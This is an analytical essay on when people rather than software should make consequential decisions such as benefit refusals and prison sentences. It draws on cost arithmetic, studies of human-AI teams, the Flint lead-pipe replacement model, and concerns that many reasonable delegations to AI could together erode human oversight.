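In the benefit case, an official who earns $50 an hour and spends half an hour on a refusal costs $25. The wait costs the claimant $10 on average. If officials get 7% of these cases wrong, the software gets 5% wrong and each mistake does $2,000 of harm, the officials' extra mistakes add an average of 0.02 × $2,000 = $40 per case, which brings the total to $75. An official should decide refusals if having someone weigh the case and answer for it is worth more than $75.

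Someone who cares only about results would set V at zero. They would still keep an official who was over 1.75 percentage points more accurate than the software, because preventing the software's extra mistakes would be worth more than the $35 cost of her time and the delay.

V is the hardest figure to estimate. An agency could count how many claimants choose an official when software is quicker, but what they would pay for one depends on how much money they have, and people claiming disability benefits tend to have little. The formula also adds together different people's gains and losses, so a large enough V can outweigh the losses of the two extra claimants in every 100 who suffer a mistake.

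The arithmetic is just as easy for a prison sentence. If judges get 10% of sentences wrong and software 8%, and each error deprives someone of a year of liberty that we value at $200,000, the software's lower error rate alone is worth $4,000 per sentence. But these error rates are harder to measure than those of predictions. We can check whether a man reoffended, but we have no independent record of how many years he deserved. If the software learned from past sentences and we count any departure from them as an error, we have assumed that the judges who gave those sentences were right.

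The formula also assumes that a person and a machine produce the same thing. This is more or less true of a benefit refusal, because the claimant loses the same money whoever refuses her. It may not be true of a prison sentence, because part of what makes four years in prison a legitimate punishment may be that an accountable person condemned the crime. If so, software that orders four years has not produced the same sentence at lower cost. No value of V can correct for that, because V is supposed to vary while the rest stays the same.

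### Three arrangements for 100,000 claims

An agency chooses one arrangement for a whole class of decisions, so a small difference per claim can add up to a large one. Suppose an agency receives 100,000 claims a year and refuses 20% of them, and an official needs half an hour for each claim she considers. If 10% of the refused claimants appeal, officials hear 2,000 appeals a year. The figures in the table are for an agency with ten officials, who each work 1,600 hours a year.

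| Arrangement | Hours of officials' time | Time ten officials would need | Who is most likely to lose out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person decides every claim | 50,000 | Just over three years | Everyone in the queue, including people with obvious claims |
| A person decides only refusals | 10,000 | About seven and a half months | Refused claimants who wait, and people who receive too small an award |
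| A person hears appeals | 1,000 | About three weeks | Wrongly refused people who never appeal |

If officials decided every claim, 80,000 people whom the software could have paid immediately would have to join the queue. The agency would need 31 or 32 officials to keep up with a year's claims. With only ten, it would probably press them to work faster, until some were signing decisions without reviewing the claims.

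Having officials decide only the refusals lets the agency pay the easy claims at once. This costs $75 for each of 20,000 cases, or $1.5 million a year, by the formula's figures. But no official checks the claims that the software grants. A woman entitled to the higher rate of benefit might get the lower one without anyone noticing, and the agency would pay some people who don't qualify. An official who sees only claims the software has flagged for refusal may also start to assume that the flags are right.

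Leaving people to appeal is far cheaper, at $50,000 for the officials' time. But if the software wrongly refuses 1,000 people, or 5% of the 20,000, and they appeal at the same rate as everyone else, 900 of them will never reach an official. Even if they were three times as likely to appeal, 700 would not.

The agency could find these mistakes without much staff time. Checking a random 5% of the 18,000 refusals that nobody appeals would mean reviewing 900 files, which would take 450 hours. If 900 of the 18,000 refusals are mistakes, the agency would expect to find about 45, enough to show whether something is badly wrong. This wouldn't help with the other 855 mistakes unless the agency then looked for them.

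### Whether people and machines do better together

The human error rate in the formula should be the rate at which an official makes mistakes when she has the software's advice, since that is how she will work. Researchers have measured this many times. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They used Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

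On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). The combination did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

Two tasks from one of these experiments show the pattern:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
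|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% correct | 69% correct |
| Identifying birds in images | 81% correct | 73% correct | 90% correct |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. In the task involving reviews, participants overruled the AI too often when it was right. In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's output.

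These experiments mostly came before modern language models, but newer evidence shows a similar pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covered 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which had been in the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons had tested the AI by itself, so the second figure rests on much less evidence. AI agents carried out the review, from finding papers to extracting numbers, with only small checks by humans.

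Results varied widely between experiments. Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, although the analysis cannot show that dividing the work was the reason. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) similarly concludes that when the AI is already stronger and someone can check the answer, adding a person to the decision has repeatedly made results worse, unless the collaboration was carefully designed.

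Advice from software still makes a responsible person much cheaper. On the hotel reviews, a person working alone would make 18 more mistakes per 100 than the software, but a person with its advice would make four more. At $2,000 per mistake, the last term of the formula would fall from $360 to $80. On the bird images, the term would be minus $340, so the person would be worth keeping even if nobody valued responsibility.

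But V and the error rate are not independent. An official can lower her error rate to the software's by always agreeing with it, but then she no longer exercises responsible judgement. An agency that tells officials to overrule the software less often may therefore improve accuracy by removing the judgement it was keeping them for. Dividing the work might avoid this. For example, the software could check dates and earnings while the official judges what the claimant's pain prevents her from doing.

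### Flint's lead pipes

Flint, Michigan, gave up an effective model without gaining a more responsible decision. In 2014 a state-appointed manager switched the city's water supply to the Flint River to save money. Nobody treated the water properly, so it drew lead out of old pipes and into people's homes. The city began replacing the pipes in 2016, but its poor records didn't show where they were.

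Researchers built a model that used facts such as a home's age, value and location to estimate how likely it was to have a dangerous pipe. By the end of 2017, crews had inspected 8,833 homes and replaced pipes at 6,228 of them, or about 70%, according to Route Fifty's *How a Feel-Good AI Story Went Wrong in Flint* (2019). Flint then hired AECOM, an engineering firm, which did not use the model's predictions. By mid-December 2018, AECOM had inspected 10,531 properties and found pipes to replace at 1,567, or 15%.

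The Fifth Ward probably had the most lead pipes left. Between January and August 2018, crews dug at 163 homes there and found lead at 156. In the Second Ward they dug at 1,220 and found it at 46.

Webb, Abernethy and Schwartz (2020), in *Getting the Lead Out*, calculate what this did to the cost. Contractors received $5,000 for replacing a pipe and $3,000 for a dig that found nothing to replace. If r is the share of digs that find a dangerous pipe, each replacement costs

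$5,000 + (1/r − 1) × $3,000

on average. At a success rate of 70%, that is about $6,300. At 15% it is $22,000, because crews dig nearly six useless holes for every pipe they replace. Webb and Schwartz had worked on the model, so they had an interest in showing its value, but the hit rates came from public records of the digs.

The city had reasons for what it did. The mayor, Karen Weaver, wanted work done in every ward, and residents complained when crews worked on a neighbour's house but not theirs. Crews had also missed lead in some pipes after exposing only a short section, so she wanted full excavations. AECOM's project manager said that residents would not trust a computer model. Residents had good reason to be suspicious, since officials had dismissed their complaints about the water.

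Still, spreading the digging equally did not treat people equally in the way that mattered most, because a family with a lead pipe in the Fifth Ward had to wait while crews confirmed that hundreds of homes elsewhere had copper. People were in charge throughout, yet a lawyer for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group suing the city, complained that the city could not explain how it chose where to dig. The model at least gave the city a reason for putting one address ahead of another.

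In February 2019 the parties amended an earlier settlement to require a more efficient way of finding the pipes, according to NRDC's *Concerned Pastors for Social Action v. Khouri*. The city returned to the model, and the success rate recovered to nearly its old level. The work still took years, and in 2024 a court found the city in contempt for missing deadlines.

Crews inspected the last pipe in the summer of 2026. Michigan Public's *End of the Line* (2026) reports that they had dug at about 31,930 addresses, replaced 11,600 lead pipes and found copper at 18,950. Flint eventually gave almost everyone the certainty that Weaver had promised. Checking every pipe was compatible with using the model. Eric Schwartz, one of the researchers, supported doing both, with the model setting the order, according to Michigan Public's *In Flint, algorithm predicts lead pipe locations as replacement work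 continues* (2019). Residents could reasonably refuse to rely on a prediction that their water was safe. They had much less reason to want a person to choose which street came first, as long as someone was responsible for the plan.

### The features of a task

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, gives a more detailed framework for deciding what to delegate. It covers both people and AI agents, whether they are delegating a task or receiving one. It lists 11 features of a task, and five of them bear most directly on whether a person should decide. The ratings below apply those five to four familiar cases.

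| Feature | Spam filter | Benefit refusal | Prison sentence | Condolence letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criticality: how bad failure would be | Low | High | Very high | Low |
| Verifiability: how easily someone can check the result | High | Moderate | Low | Low |
| Reversibility: how far someone can undo the effects | High, if it keeps deleted mail | Moderate | Low | Low once he has sent it |
| Contextuality: how much background the task needs, and how sensitive it is | Low | High | High | High |
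| Subjectivity: how far success is a matter of preference | Low | Moderate | High | High |

Arranging a delegation, monitoring it and checking the result all take time. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose skipping their elaborate procedures for tasks too short, certain and unimportant to justify them. They would delegate a more serious task only if someone can verify its result precisely. Otherwise, they would split it into smaller parts until someone can check each one.

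Dividing a decision into parts that can be checked works well for a disability claim that depends on several facts. In criminal sentencing, software might verify a man's record and find the range of permitted penalties, but that would not settle what he deserves. Dividing that question further would not make it easier to check, and might mean that nobody judged the case as a whole.

The framework balances cost, speed, quality and privacy against each other, but Tomašev and colleagues fear that agents competing on price will skip expensive safety checks. They want "safety floors" for tasks such as handling health data or financial transactions, with checks that nobody may drop for the sake of efficiency. Even someone who cares only about results has reason to support a fixed requirement, because a rule that allows exceptions may produce worse results once competitors start looking for them.

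The framework is less suited to tasks that matter because of who does them. When a task is subjective, it recommends that a person specify what they want and give feedback on drafts. A man who did this for a condolence letter would have to think about his friend, which is much of what the friend would want. But under the framework, his involvement is meant to get the letter right, so an assistant that could predict his preferences perfectly would have no reason to ask him.

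### What better machines change

As software improves, the reasons that depend on its mistakes become weaker. If the benefit software made no mistakes, the last term of the formula would rise from $40 to 0.07 × $2,000 = $140, and V would have to exceed $175 instead of $75. The term could not rise above $140, because even perfect software can prevent only the mistakes that people would have made. Someone who valued a responsible judgement at $200 would still keep the official.

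More reliable software also weakens the argument for keeping a person in case something unexpected happens. It might eventually weaken the argument from moral judgement too, if software came to recognise when a rule was cruel. Greater reliability doesn't affect the reason for writing one's own condolence letter, or Sparrow's demand that someone answer for a killing. It doesn't affect Susienka's point about respect either, since she already assumed that the software agreed with human experts.

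*When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) describes a coming dilemma in which people must either make their own decisions and accept worse outcomes or submit to machines that decide better. The dilemma is real for medical diagnosis but less serious for decisions such as choosing a career, where making the choice oneself is part of the outcome.

Better software can also leave officials more time for human judgement. If it grants the 80,000 easy claims without help, an agency that kept enough staff for 50,000 hours of work could spend two and a half hours on every refused claimant instead of half an hour. An official could phone the claimant, ask about her bad days and write reasons she could use in an appeal. Whether this happens depends on how the agency uses the time it saves. At the hearing on the VA's use of AI, one member of Congress complained that the department had cut 2,700 claims examiners since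 January 2025.

Some problems get worse as software improves. Officials who stop judging cases may forget how, as Susienka and Danaher feared. Tomašev and colleagues add that junior staff may never learn, because software now does the simple tasks they used to practise on. They suggest deliberately giving people some work that a machine could do more efficiently. In the formula, this would look like a waste of money on each claim, because the benefit comes in later cases, which somebody will still know how to judge.

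### When reasonable delegations add up

This points to a more general objection to deciding case by case. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that each handover of human judgement to AI agents can look reasonable and stay well controlled, while together the handovers gradually disempower people. Faster arrangements tend to drive out slower ones that include a person. Market forces do little to stop this, because people's loss of dignity or of control over their lives adds almost nothing to any company's costs.

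Decisions that are each sound can still cause harm when added together. For example, a country might have 50 benefits offices with ten experienced officials each, and need at least 200 such officials to hear appeals, test the software and take over if it fails. Each office that automates its refusals keeps two officials and lets eight go. After 37 offices have done so, 204 officials remain, and after the 38th there are 196. The 38th office made the same calculation as the first, with the same savings and error rates, and its own accounts didn't show that the country would no longer have enough officials to check the system.

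The loss may also affect people's power to change course. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that individually reasonable decisions can together weaken the institutions people use to challenge decisions and revise objectives. If so, people might still have a legal right to appeal when nobody knows enough to decide the appeal any longer. One anonymous participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, thought cheap, practical controls seldom deal with this kind of failure.

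Delegation can also have collective effects when many people consult the same system. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, cite work on "algorithmic monoculture", in which shared software can leave society worse off even though it makes each user's decisions more accurate. If every employer used the same highly accurate screening program, an applicant it misjudged would be rejected everywhere, whereas less accurate managers might have disagreed about her. People may also absorb the values built into a system's advice without noticing them.

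This objection doesn't apply to every kind of reliance. People have handed over arithmetic and navigation without losing control of their lives, and relying on a doctor often gives a patient more control over hers. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which studies how people use language models, says that deference is not inherently a problem. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno accept that AI advice can help people who can't afford a professional. They add that most studies measure what people intend to do or say they do, so nobody yet knows how often people adopt AI's answers to important questions without thinking much for themselves.

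The objection is strongest when delegation is hard to reverse. A family that dislikes its meal-planning app can go back to choosing dinner the next day, but a state that has dismissed its caseworkers might need years to train new ones. Keeping a person in every decision would be an expensive way to preserve those skills, and it wouldn't work if that person only signed off on the software's decisions. A legislature could instead require a minimum number of experienced officials across all 50 offices and have them decide a share of claims without the software's advice. A single office has little reason to pay for this itself, because the other 49 would get most of the benefit.
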